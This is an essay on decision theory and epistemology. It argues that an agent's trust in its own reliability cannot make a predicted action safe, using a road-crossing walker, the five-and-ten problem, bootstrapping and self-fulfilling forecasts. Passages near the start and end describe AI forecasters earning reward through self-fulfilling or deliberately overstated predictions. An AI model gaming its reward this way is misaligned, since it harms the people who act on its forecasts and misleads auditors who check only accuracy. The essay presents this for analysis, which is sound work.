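# Why an agent cannot justify an action as safe merely because a predictor says it will take that action

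## The argument and the terms it uses

An agent is a person or machine that chooses among actions. Sometimes an agent receives a prediction of its own action before it acts. If it also believes that it only takes safe actions, the prediction seems to imply that the predicted action is safe. This inference is circular when the agent uses it as its reason for acting. Versions of the problem appear in decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose), mathematical logic, and work on AI systems that predict behaviour and then act on the predictions.

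Take a walker at the kerb of a busy road. She believes that she crosses roads only when they are clear, and she has good reason to: she always looks first, and in years of walking she has never stepped in front of a car. This time, before she has looked, a predictor with an excellent record tells her that she will cross now. She concludes that the road is clear and steps out without looking. Her reasoning runs:

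1. I take an action only if it is safe.
2. The predictor says that I will take action *a* (here, crossing now).
3. The predictor is accurate.
4. So *a* is safe.
5. So I may take *a* on that ground.

A predictor is a person, machine or model that predicts which action an agent will take. An announcement is a prediction that the agent learns before it acts, so a forecast that stays in a sealed envelope does not count. A safe action is one that does not lead to a specified bad outcome in the agent's actual situation. For the walker, the bad outcome is a collision, and whether crossing is safe depends on the traffic, not on what she knows about it. Step 1 is the reliability premise, the agent's belief that if it takes an action, that action is safe.

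The argument is valid up to step 4. Steps 2 and 3 give "I will cross", and step 1 gives "if I cross, the road is clear", so together they imply "the road is clear". If a lorry hits the walker, then, one of her premises was false. It was the reliability premise in step 1, since the predictor correctly said that she would cross.

That premise had been true because of a safety check, which is any process that makes an agent's actions depend on whether they are safe. Her check is looking at the road. Step 5 gives her a reason to cross that doesn't require looking, and once she acts on it, her crossing no longer depends on the state of the road.

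The change is easiest to see in her policy, the rule for what she does in each situation, including after each announcement. Her old policy was to look and cross only if the road was clear, whatever anyone had told her, and her new one is to cross when the predictor announces that she will.

| Policy | The road is clear | A lorry is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Look, and cross only if the road is clear | She crosses safely, and the announcement "you will cross" is true | She stays on the kerb, so an accurate predictor does not announce a crossing |
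| Cross whenever the predictor announces it | She crosses safely, and the announcement is true | After the announcement she crosses in front of the lorry, and the announcement is true |

An accurate announcement that she will cross rules out the lorry under the old policy but not under the new one, because she now crosses whenever the announcement says she will, whether or not the lorry is coming.

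The walker's years without an accident are very little evidence about what happens when someone crosses because a predictor says they will. She built up that record while looking, so it is evidence about what happens when she looks.

She can keep step 4 in one case, when it is settled that she will look no matter what she hears. The reliability premise then holds, the announcement does indicate a clear road, and she can believe that the road is clear while she checks. She loses her entitlement to that conclusion only if she relies on it instead of looking.

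This mistake differs from fatalism, though both can lead someone to walk into traffic. Clark (2001), in *How Determinists Cross the Street*, considers a fatalist who reasons that he will either get across or be hit, that the future is fixed, and that precautions therefore make no difference. Clark replies that the way a person crosses is one of the causes of the outcome. The desire to live leads people to keep their eyes open, which improves their chances, even if earlier causes determine all of this. The walker would agree. She thinks looking matters a great deal, and she relies on its result as if she had already looked. Clark's reply still applies to her because she never takes the look that was supposed to produce that result.

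### Truth, safety and justification

The walker's argument is persuasive partly because it shifts between claims about truth, safety and justification. The prediction is true if she crosses. The crossing is safe if no collision follows. She is justified in crossing if she has good grounds for thinking it safe, given how she is actually deciding.

Any of these can hold without the others. If she steps out without looking and the road is empty, the prediction is true and the crossing is safe, but she is not justified in crossing. If she looks carefully both ways and is then hit by a car driving in the dark without headlights, the prediction is true and she is justified, but the crossing is not safe. If she sees an empty road but stops to tie a shoelace, the prediction is false, although crossing would have been safe.

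Truth is the easiest of the three to secure when the agent listens to the predictor. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes a person, Bob, who relies on a learning machine to decide what to do. The machine learns a model of Bob's behaviour, with its own model of itself filled in as part of the input, and uses this to construct a prediction that Bob will fulfil if he believes it. The construction has to get Bob's response right, but that response need not be good for him.

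*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives an example where the response to a prediction is plainly bad. In ordinary supervised learning, where a system is trained on questions with known answers, the correct answers do not depend on the system's outputs. This may not hold for a system that forecasts share prices online, because people may trade on a forecast before the price used to score it is set. Suppose the system predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust the system enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt. The system then receives full reward for accuracy, and an auditor who checked only its record would find no problem. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because the agent (here the traders) learns or believes it.

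Step 3 of the walker's argument gives her this kind of accuracy. She needs accuracy that depends on the traffic, and she cannot tell from a record of correct announcements alone which kind she has.

### The five-and-ten argument

In the best-known statement of the pattern, which involves no predictor, an agent that wants money must choose between $5 and $10. In the version on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of this problem, the agent reasons roughly as follows: Suppose I choose the $5. I am a money-optimizer, so if I choose $5, $5 must be more than $10. So the $5 is the better option, and I should choose it.

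"I am a money-optimizer" corresponds to the reliability premise, because it means that I take an option only if it is the best one available. "Suppose I choose the $5" corresponds to the announcement. Because the agent assumes its judgment is good, it infers that the $5 is a good choice, and then takes the $5 because of that inference, without evaluating the option itself.

Someone reliable has told the walker that she will cross, so she believes it. The money-optimizer only supposes that it will choose $5, and it should be able to drop that supposition along with everything that depended on it. Its error is to treat a conclusion drawn from the supposition as a fact about the money.

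The absurdity is also much easier to spot with money. Everyone knows that $5 is less than $10, so a reader who sees the opposite conclusion looks for the mistake. The walker has not looked at the road, so concluding "The road is clear" contradicts nothing she knows. The same bad step goes unnoticed because that conclusion is also usually true when she crosses.

The LessWrong entry has a second version, sometimes called the heavy ghost problem, in which different reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The agent examines statements of the form "if I do X, I get utility y" (utility being a number for how much the agent values an outcome) and does the X with the highest y. It reasons that $10 is worth more than $5, so it will never choose $5, so "I choose $5" is false. In elementary logic, a conditional with a false first half counts as true whatever its second half is. "If I choose $5, I get a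 utility of a million" is therefore true, and so is the same statement with any larger number. The agent's certainty that it won't choose $5 thus makes the $5 look better than any accurate estimate for the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

The entry notes that whether an algorithm makes this mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself. An agent that could not establish in advance that it would refuse the $5 would never get the false "if" clause that the mistake requires. The formal version of the problem makes this precise with Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

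*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) quotes a more general form of the pattern from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. An agent has actions A1, A2 and so on, each worth its number. The agent considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. It then considers A6 and reasons that, because it maximizes utility and knows another choice is worth 7, it would choose A6 only if A6 were worth at least 7. By supposing that it chooses A6, the agent therefore wrongly concludes that A6 is worth at least 7, when it is worth 6.

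Yudkowsky answers that "if" has two readings. The inference is right on the evidential reading, because learning that a competent maximizer really did choose A6 over A7 is evidence for A6. It is wrong on the counterfactual reading, which concerns what would happen if the agent took an action, including one it will not take. To evaluate counterfactuals, Yudkowsky borrows a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One sets the choice by hand, cuts its links to whatever would normally have produced it, and works out only what follows from it. This removes the link to the reasons that would have led a maximizer to A6, so the hypothetical choice of A6 leaves its value at 6. Similarly, the walker would imagine stepping off the kerb with the traffic as it is, including any lorries.

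Drescher replied that he agreed about A6. He had offered the example to show that anyone who reasons about hypothetical actions has to specify what to hold fixed, and that different choices give "if" different senses.

### Choice in a deterministic agent

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, argues that an agent whose actions follow from earlier causes still makes genuine choices. In a passage that Clark quotes in his review of the book, Drescher defines choice as "a process of examining assertions about what would be the case" under each action, followed by a selection according to preference. Such an agent therefore needs these ifs, even though only one action will happen and the predictor has just said which. The process is mechanical, but it still takes place even though its result was determined in advance. Drescher remarks that a motor, similarly, really exerts force even if physics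 had already determined that it would.

Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) illustrates this with a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will happen in it. An agent stands with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge, so it moves right. Although the agent was never going to move left, it needed to be correct about what would happen if it did, because that answer kept it from moving left.

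If this agent adopts the walker's premise that it moves only to good places, then when it considers moving left, it infers that the left must be a good place. Its reasoning no longer includes the cliff, which was its only reason not to move left. Drescher does not draw this out in the talk, but it shows why the agent has to evaluate each option from the landscape. Its good record at choosing results from such evaluations and cannot replace them.

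Clark reports that the book also uses an example of safely crossing the street, which Drescher places just before Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice and prediction. Drescher's position on Newcomb's problem is more controversial, and at first it seems to give the walker's reasoning more support. He holds that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of things that its action does not cause. In the talk he imagines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if its state then, under the laws of physics, led to his raising his right hand now. If he wants the past to have had that property, he need only raise his hand. Doing so does not change the past, but he cannot raise his hand unless the universe had that property.

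The same reasoning does not work for the walker, who might claim that if she were to cross, the road would turn out to have been clear, even though crossing cannot change whether it is. Physical law connects Drescher's raising his hand to the distant past, and that connection holds even if he raises it on a whim. The walker's crossings go with clear roads because she looks first. If she crosses on a whim, or because a predictor says she will, the road may not be clear.

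There is no settled way to draw this line in general. Drescher says in the talk that he has no formal theory of the "would be-if" relation, and that existing accounts of counterfactuals may not be the right ones for making choices. A review of *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor (2009) accepts his conclusions about Newcomb's problem but not this part of the reasoning. Drescher's relation lies somewhere between causation and correlation, and the reviewer cannot see why it should count for more than a correlation unless it is causation after all. The walker's case does not depend on this dispute, because once she stops looking, she has neither causation nor correlation to rely on.

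Unlike the chooser in Newcomb's problem, the walker also hears the prediction. In that problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the chooser will take that box alone and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. Drescher points out that the closed lid keeps the chooser from learning what the predictor's simulation predicted, so the simulation can predict the choice without predicting its own result. Because the walker hears the prediction, her predictor has to predict what she will do after hearing it.

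## What a prediction tells an observer and what it tells the agent

Suppose a second person stands beside the walker with his back to the traffic. He knows that she always looks before she crosses, and he hears the predictor's forecast that she will cross now. He concludes that the road is clear. He reasons from the same premises as she does, but his inference is good because it doesn't stop her from looking, whereas hers does.

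*On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) compares using another person's beliefs as an indicator of the facts to reading a thermometer, and asks whether one should treat oneself the same way. The bystander uses the walker to detect traffic. She can use herself this way too, for instance by trusting what she saw a few seconds ago, but only if she looked.

If the walker crosses because the predictor said she would, the bystander's inference that it is safe to cross is as bad as hers. His inference also fails if he steps out because she is about to, while she steps out because she sees him doing so, since each assumes the other has looked and neither has.

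### The road in numbers

Suppose the road is clear 70% of the time when the walker arrives at the kerb, and that looking gives her the right answer 99% of the time, whether the road is clear or not. (Real pedestrians do much better, but round figures simplify the arithmetic.) Suppose also that the predictor is always right about whether she will cross.

If she crosses exactly when the road looks clear, a crossing can come about in two ways:

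- The road is clear and she sees that it is: 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693.
- A vehicle is coming and she misses it: 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003.

She therefore crosses on 0.693 + 0.003 = 0.696 of all occasions, and

P(clear given crossing) = 0.693 / 0.696 ≈ 99.6%.

The bystander, who would have said 70% before the announcement, can now say 99.6%.

Now suppose that she crosses on the announcement alone, and that the predictor announces a crossing every time. She crosses on every occasion, so

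P(clear given crossing) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 70%.

The announcement does not change the probability. This is also true if the predictor announces crossings only on Tuesdays, or at random, as long as traffic does not affect when it announces them.

Finally, suppose that on half of the occasions, whatever the traffic, she crosses on the announcement, and on the other half she looks.

- Crossings on a clear road: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.6965.
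- Crossings in front of a vehicle: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.1515.

P(clear given crossing) = 0.6965 / (0.6965 + 0.1515) = 0.6965 / 0.848 ≈ 82%.

This is a little below the midpoint between 70% and 99.6% because she crosses more often when she doesn't look, so more than half of her crossings are made without looking. Over 2,000 visits to the kerb, she would step in front of a vehicle 6 times if she always looked, 303 times if she looked half the time, and 600 times if she never looked.

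How strongly her crossing indicates a clear road depends on how many times more likely she is to cross when the road is clear than when it isn't. For the walker who always looks, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.01, or 99. The odds of a clear road start at 7 to 3, and her crossing multiplies them by 99, which gives 693 to 3. For the walker who follows announcements, the ratio is 1, so her crossing is no evidence that the road is clear.

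If she skips looking even one time in ten, the ratio falls from 99 to about 9, and the share of her crossings that put her in front of a vehicle rises from 0.4% to 4.5%.

Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* uses notation that distinguishes observing an event from making it happen by intervention. For the walker who always looks, P(clear|cross), the probability that the road is clear given that she is seen crossing, is 99.6%. P(clear|do(cross)), the probability that the road is clear if someone pushes her off the kerb at a random moment, is only 70%. For a walker who decides to cross based on announcements alone, both probabilities are 70%. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of probability should guide a choice.

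### Announcements that carry information about the road

Some announcements do give the walker a reason to think the road is clear. Suppose the predictor watches the road through a camera and announces a crossing only when it detects no traffic. If the camera is as accurate as her eyes, the earlier calculation applies, and the road is clear 99.6% of the times she hears the announcement. She can then rely on the announcement to cross, because the predictor has already checked for traffic. But she needs a reason to believe the predictor works this way, and a record of correct predictions cannot give her one.

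A predictor with no view of the road may instead forecast the result of a look she has yet to take. This also makes a clear road 99.6% likely. If the predictor is never wrong, she already knows that the road will look clear to her, but if she skips the look for that reason, the figure falls to 70%. She can still use the forecast for other things, such as picking up her bags in advance. If she then looks and sees a lorry, the predictor was wrong and she should stay where she is.

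An announcement may also reflect a check that she has already made. Suppose she looks, decides to cross, and then a predictor that watched her decide announces that she will cross. The announcement is correlated with a clear road, but it gives her no evidence beyond what she saw. If she counted it as a second look, she would multiply the odds of a clear road by 99 twice instead of once, and wrongly put the chance at 99.996%. The announcement would help her if a phone call had made her forget what she saw, provided the traffic hadn't changed since she looked.

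An announcement gives independent information about safety only if it would have been different had the action been unsafe. The announcements in all these cases pass this test. Silence counts as a difference, so the predictor with the camera can pass without issuing warnings.

The walker might misapply this test by saying that if a lorry had been coming, she would not have crossed, so the predictor would not have announced a crossing. That answer assumes the reliability premise, which is what is in doubt. She has to trace how a lorry would have changed the announcement, for example by appearing on the camera or by being visible when she looked. If she is going to cross without looking and the predictor has no view of the road, a lorry could not have changed the announcement.

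Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, includes a similar test in an account of checking. On this account, someone checks that a claim is true if she intentionally uses a suitable method to find out whether it is true, and the method accurately indicates that it is. A suitable method must above all be sensitive, meaning that it would not indicate that the claim was true if it were false. Melchior calls a method "monotonous" if it gives the same answer whether or not the claim is true. If a predictor announces a crossing regardless of the traffic, listening to it is a monotonous way to find out whether the road is safe to cross.

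Sensitivity is more controversial as a condition on knowledge, which is how the philosopher Robert Nozick used it in 1981. Critics pointed out that inductive beliefs often fail it, though induction can plausibly give us knowledge. Someone who has lived for years on a dead-end street may know that it is empty at four in the morning, even though she would still believe it was empty on the one night when a van was coming. Melchior therefore requires sensitivity for checking but not for knowing. The walker may have other good reasons to think that a road is clear, but an announcement that fails the test can't add to them or replace looking.

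### Long practice as a reason not to look

One might object that people rightly act on well-tested habits without checking each time, as when they climb stairs without testing every step. Someone who has climbed stairs safely for years seems to have stronger evidence in that record than in a single glance, which is wrong one time in a hundred, and it is hard to see what she could rely on if not the record.

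A record of safe outcomes supports a habit only while whatever produced those outcomes continues. Stairs hold people up because they are sound, and they stay sound when people stop thinking about them. An experienced walker may glance at the road before crossing without noticing that she does so. Her record of safe crossings supports this habit, which includes the glance, but not a habit of crossing without it.

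Suppose she has crossed a thousand times, always after looking. She would expect the same results whether crossing blind was nearly harmless or very dangerous, so she cannot learn from them which it is. She would learn much more from ten blind crossings. If the road is clear 70% of the time, the chance that all ten go well is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

Her overall average can also hide the change. If she makes a thousand crossings after looking and then ten on announcements alone, she should expect the road to have been clear for about 99.3% of all 1,010 crossings, even though her next crossing on an announcement has only a 70% chance of being safe.

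She might try to avoid this by testing the predictor before relying on it. For a year she records its announcements but keeps looking before she crosses, and she finds that the road was clear 99.6% of the time when it announced a crossing. Even this high rate doesn't show that she can safely stop looking, because the predictor may have been predicting decisions that she based on looking. If so, its announcements will stop tracking the traffic as soon as she stops looking.

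A safeguard can spoil the test in the same way. Suppose she stops looking, but a friend watches the road and holds her back whenever a vehicle is coming. An accurate predictor will now predict a crossing only when the friend is going to let her go, so these predictions will again coincide with a clear road. She needs to know where the predictor gets its information, and she can't tell this from a good record collected while someone is watching the road.

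### Bootstrapping

Philosophers call a related mistake bootstrapping, in which someone uses a source's own reports to establish that the source is reliable. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes the best-known example, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

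Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is reliable, so on this view Roxanne is justified in believing its readings, and the rest seems to follow by ordinary reasoning. Yet she has never checked the gauge against anything else, such as a dipstick.

Cohen (2010) gives a version with coloured cards in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. A man who wants to test his colour vision looks at a card, sees that it looks red, concludes that it is red, and counts this as a success. He does the same with every other card. Cohen points out that the man can know before he starts that every trial will count as a success, so the trials cannot confirm that his colour vision is reliable.

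Titelbaum turns this thought into a general definition. An agent who plans to investigate a claim is making a "no-lose investigation" if three things hold:

1. She does not yet have justification for the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation will not leave her with justification for denying it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will leave her with justification for it.

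Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow such investigations, except in a few special cases such as memory loss. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are true.

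The walker is in the king's position if she knows that the predictor will say she crosses regardless of the traffic. If the announcement could justify her belief that the road was clear, she could investigate the traffic with no risk of an unwelcome answer. Titelbaum's definition is useful when people disagree about what the predictor would have said, because it concerns what the agent knows in advance and doesn't require choosing a theory of counterfactuals.

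*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a shorter form of the mistake, closer to the walker's. Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves, who answer them incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes. But a knave would also have said yes. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight only from 33% to 40%, and only because half of the fools would have said no.

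Barnett's diagnosis is that nobody is justified in trusting a source without prior justification for believing it reliable. This diagnosis fits Roxanne and Raymond, who start with no evidence about their sources. The walker starts with plenty of evidence about hers, but all her evidence about safety comes from crossings she made after looking.

Whether she meets Barnett's requirement therefore depends on how one describes the process she is using. Reliabilists face a similar difficulty when they reply to Vogel that bootstrapping is unreliable because people can apply it to bad sources as well as good ones. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* lists the problem of identifying the relevant type of process among Vogel's objections to this reply. The choice of description is easier in the road-crossing case. "One of my crossings" and "a crossing without looking" both describe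 what the walker is about to do, but only the second includes the fact that changes her risk.

The parallel with Roxanne fails because the walker's reasoning affects its source. Roxanne's gauge keeps working whatever she concludes about it, so she ends up with a true but unjustified belief. The walker's conclusion leads her to stop looking, which removes the reason her crossings were safe.

For this reason, much of the debate about how to block bootstrapping matters less for the walker. Vogel proposed that nobody can justify belief in a rule's reliability by applying that rule. Cohen objects that this would also rule out the individual colour judgments that Vogel wanted to keep. Weisberg proposed a "no feedback" principle, which blocks a conclusion reached through intermediate steps if the original premises do not support it on their own. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply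 that Weisberg's principle is too broad and that more modest restrictions are enough. They are all looking for the bad step in an argument whose steps each seem acceptable. The walker's argument has a simpler fault, since she loses her grounds for the reliability premise when she decides not to look.

Bootstrapping is a more direct danger when the walker keeps her record. Cohen discusses Weisberg's example of Starla, who knows that a newspaper is reliable, reads its first sentence, concludes that it is true, and becomes slightly more confident in the next one. Cohen agrees with Weisberg that this extra confidence is unjustified. Starla already knew that the first sentence was probably true, and learning what it says gives her no more evidence that the paper is reliable. Similarly, the walker should count only crossings whose outcome she has observed, and must not record "the predictor said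 I would cross, so the road was clear" as another success.

A sceptic could reply that looking has the same problem, because the walker's trust in her eyes rests partly on things she has seen. According to Titelbaum, James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* takes a middle position, which condemns trusting a witness merely because he says he is reliable but allows the critical use of a rich body of his testimony to judge how reliable he is. A predictor that described the traffic in detail might give the walker testimony she could assess this way, since its statements could conflict with each other or with what she could hear from the kerb. The prediction "You will cross" doesn't describe the road, so she can't check it for such conflicts.

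## Why the reasoning can license any action

The walker's reasoning supports whichever action the predictor names. If the predictor had told her that she would stay on the kerb, she would have concluded by the same reasoning that staying was safe, and she would have stayed.

The agent's response function *f* gives the action f(a) that she takes after the predictor announces *a*. The prediction comes true exactly when f(a) = a, in which case *a* is called a fixed point of *f*. A predictor that always makes an announcement and is never wrong can therefore announce only fixed points.

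The walker's rule is "do what the predictor announces, since I do only safe things". Under this rule, f(a) = a for every action she can perform, so all of them are fixed points. The clause about safety has no effect on f, since an agent that obeyed announcements without any beliefs about safety would have the same response function.

### Three paths across a marsh

Suppose three paths lead across a marsh and only the middle one will bear a person's weight. A hiker knows that exactly one path is safe, but not which one. She believes she takes only safe paths, and she takes whichever path the predictor says she will take.

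| Announcement | What she concludes | What happens | Is the prediction true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will take the left path" | The left path is safe and the others are not | She sinks | Yes |
| "You will take the middle path" | The middle path is safe and the others are not | She gets across | Yes |
| "You will take the right path" | The right path is safe and the others are not | She sinks | Yes |

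The marsh is the same in every row, but her conclusion about it changes with the announcement. The predictor is right every time.

If the predictor picks a path by rolling a die, then over 300 hikes it will make 300 correct predictions, and the hiker will get across the marsh about 100 times. If it always announces the left path, it will also be right 300 times, but she will never get across. If it has a good map of the marsh, it can be right 300 times and get her across every time. Because she always takes the path the predictor announces, its predictions are correct however it chooses them, so she cannot use its accuracy to work out which of the three predictors she has.

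Accuracy does limit what the predictor can predict if the hiker checks the ground before choosing a path, like the walker who always looks. If she tests the ground with a pole and takes the path that holds, "middle" is the only fixed point.

A partial check gives her only partial protection. Suppose she can see that the left path is flooded, so if she hears "left", she gets out the pole to test and takes the middle path. If she hears "middle" or "right", she goes that way without testing. "Middle" and "right" are now the fixed points, and if an accurate predictor chooses between them at random, she gets across half the time.

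When several announcements would come true if made, something other than accuracy must determine which one the predictor makes, and it may be a trivial tie-break. For example, a program might try the paths in alphabetical order and stop at the first announcement that would come true. If it stops at "left" because the hiker would take the left path on hearing that, then alphabetical order has determined which path she takes.

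In a forum discussion of agents that do whatever they predict they will do, one commenter compared them to a calculator. A calculator should output the answer to 2+2, which is a single number. A calculator designed to output "whatever I output for 2+2" would be correct whether it displayed 4, 5 or 900. The hiker likewise needs to know which path is safe, but she has settled for knowing which path she will take.

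Another participant objected that agents don't have to believe what people tell them, and may treat a prediction of their own behaviour as an attempt to manipulate them. If the hiker disbelieved the prediction, she wouldn't take the left path just because she heard "left". But she would still need a way to choose a path, and her predictor's record makes disbelief hard to sustain.

### An agent that defies the announcement

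In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes an agent at the opposite extreme. Researchers have a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy, as long as those people don't see the prediction. The researchers show its prediction to Bob, a rebellious test subject. He takes an action if the machine gives it a probability below 50%, and otherwise he doesn't.

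If Bob is on the kerb, he stays when he hears "you will cross" and crosses when he hears "you will stay". His response function therefore has no fixed point, so whatever the machine announces will be false.

Askell sets out three assumptions that cannot all hold:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
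- It is possible to give the predictor's output to the rebel.

She compares the conflict to the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish running. She is willing to give up the assumption of universal prediction. She suggests it may not be surprising that the failures occur where a prediction helps cause what it predicts.

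Bob is no safer than the walker for defying the predictor, because his action depends just as completely on what it announces. Anyone who wants him to step in front of a lorry need only tell him that he will stay on the kerb. The only difference is that the prediction must be false for him to end up there.

Giving Bob a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction doesn't help either. If the machine announces a 50% chance that he will cross, the true chance is 0%, and if it announces 49%, the true chance is 100%. No announced probability can be accurate, because Bob always crosses when the number is below 50% and never crosses otherwise.

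A milder rebel can have a fixed point. If he crosses with probability 1 − p when he hears a probability *p* of crossing, an announcement of 50% is correct. It is also correct for a more abrupt rebel who always crosses below 49%, never crosses above 51%, and whose probability of crossing falls steadily in between. Even Bob could have a fixed point if he tossed a fair coin to decide when he heard exactly 50%.

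In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, studied when a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts their result that at least one correct forecast exists if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and responds to the forecast continuously, meaning without jumps. Simon's argument uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, so that the two are equal along the diagonal. The response curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct.

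The theorem doesn't locate that point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that forecasters would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them, and might never find the correct forecast. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group where everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. The obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. The hiker is an extreme case, because her belief in the predictor can make any of its announcements true.

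There can also be several correct forecasts, with very different consequences. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the announced probability of a run is *p*, the actual probability is

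f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once the newspaper has printed it. Yet the bank is fairly safe under one of them and very likely to fail under another.

Suppose the newspaper starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability of a run that the forecast produces. A forecast of 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run, and repeated corrections bring it down towards 10%. A forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance, and repeated corrections bring it up towards 90%. The newspaper is honestly trying to be more accurate with every correction, but whether a run becomes likely or unlikely still depends on its starting guess.

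### Choosing the best self-fulfilling belief

If each of several beliefs would come true if held, an agent might simply choose the one with the best consequences. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, takes this view. Its example is self-confidence. People who think they are competent may work at improving and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent may give up and be proved right. The post describes each outcome as "both true and rational", and suggests that an agent's real decision is which of these fixed points to choose.

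Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory, has set out a more formal version called FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory. An ordinary agent starts with one set of probabilities. A FixDT agent starts with a function *b* that says how likely things would be if the agent held a given set of probabilities, and it then has to settle on a set *p* that satisfies two conditions:

1. The beliefs must not refute themselves, so b(p) = p.
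2. Among the beliefs that pass this test, p must have the highest expected utility.

FixDT works well in a case philosophers discuss, where a man has to leap across a chasm and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. If he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%, so his belief is accurate. The same is true of any other degree of confidence. FixDT recommends complete confidence, which gets him across.

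The jumper's confidence makes him safe, but the hiker's only causes her to take a path and doesn't make the ground any firmer. So in her case, the function *b* should let her beliefs about where she will walk affect where she walks, but not the probability that each path is safe.

Suppose old footprints lead her to give the left path a 20% chance of being the safe one, the middle path 70% and the right path 10%. Her three possible beliefs about which path she will take are all still self-fulfilling, but she now has a reason to choose among them. If getting across is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0, the beliefs have expected utilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so FixDT picks the middle path. If she learns nothing new about the marsh from the announcements, she will take the middle path whatever she hears, and an accurate predictor has to announce it.

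The ranking came from the footprints. If she used the reliability premise instead, she would reason that whichever path she takes must be safe, and give all three beliefs an expected utility of 1. FixDT would then need a tie-break. The premise also contradicts her evidence. If she were certain that she will take the left path, the premise would commit her to thinking it 100% likely to be safe, but the footprints suggest 20%. FixDT is useful to an agent that already has an independent way to compare its options, which the circular argument lacks.

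Demski doubts that an agent could learn to use FixDT well, because it sees only what happens under the belief it adopts. Suppose a good belief and a bad one would each come true if the agent adopted it. If the agent gives enough weight to a mistaken hypothesis that only the bad one would come true, it adopts the bad belief. Under that belief, the mistaken hypothesis makes the same predictions as the correct one, so the agent observes no evidence against it.

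Some fixed points are also unstable. In the bank example, a forecast of 60% is correct, but a forecast slightly above or below 60% produces an outcome even further from 60% in the same direction. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable, because small errors around them shrink. An agent that learns from its mistakes will tend to end up at a stable forecast, even if that forecast leads to a terrible outcome and an unstable one would lead to a good outcome.

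### Predictors that select on other grounds

A predictor that optimizes only its accuracy score may still favor some of the announcements it could make true over others. So the hiker can't assume that a predictor with no aims of its own would choose a harmless one.

Oesterheld and his co-authors study forecasters who try to maximize their score under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic rule, gives a forecaster twice the probability it assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. For the bank, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, while the correct forecast of 60% has 0.52. Among correct forecasts, the rule gives higher expected scores to more confident ones, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a bank that will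 probably survive to one that will probably fail.

The forecaster can score even higher with an inaccurate forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, it overstates the danger but also raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6%, according to the formula. Its expected score is then 0.892, the highest available. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is correct but another scores higher. They also describe training methods that repeatedly fit the forecast to the outcome of the previous one, without rewarding the forecaster for its influence. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to a correct forecast, but if there are several, the one they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting point.

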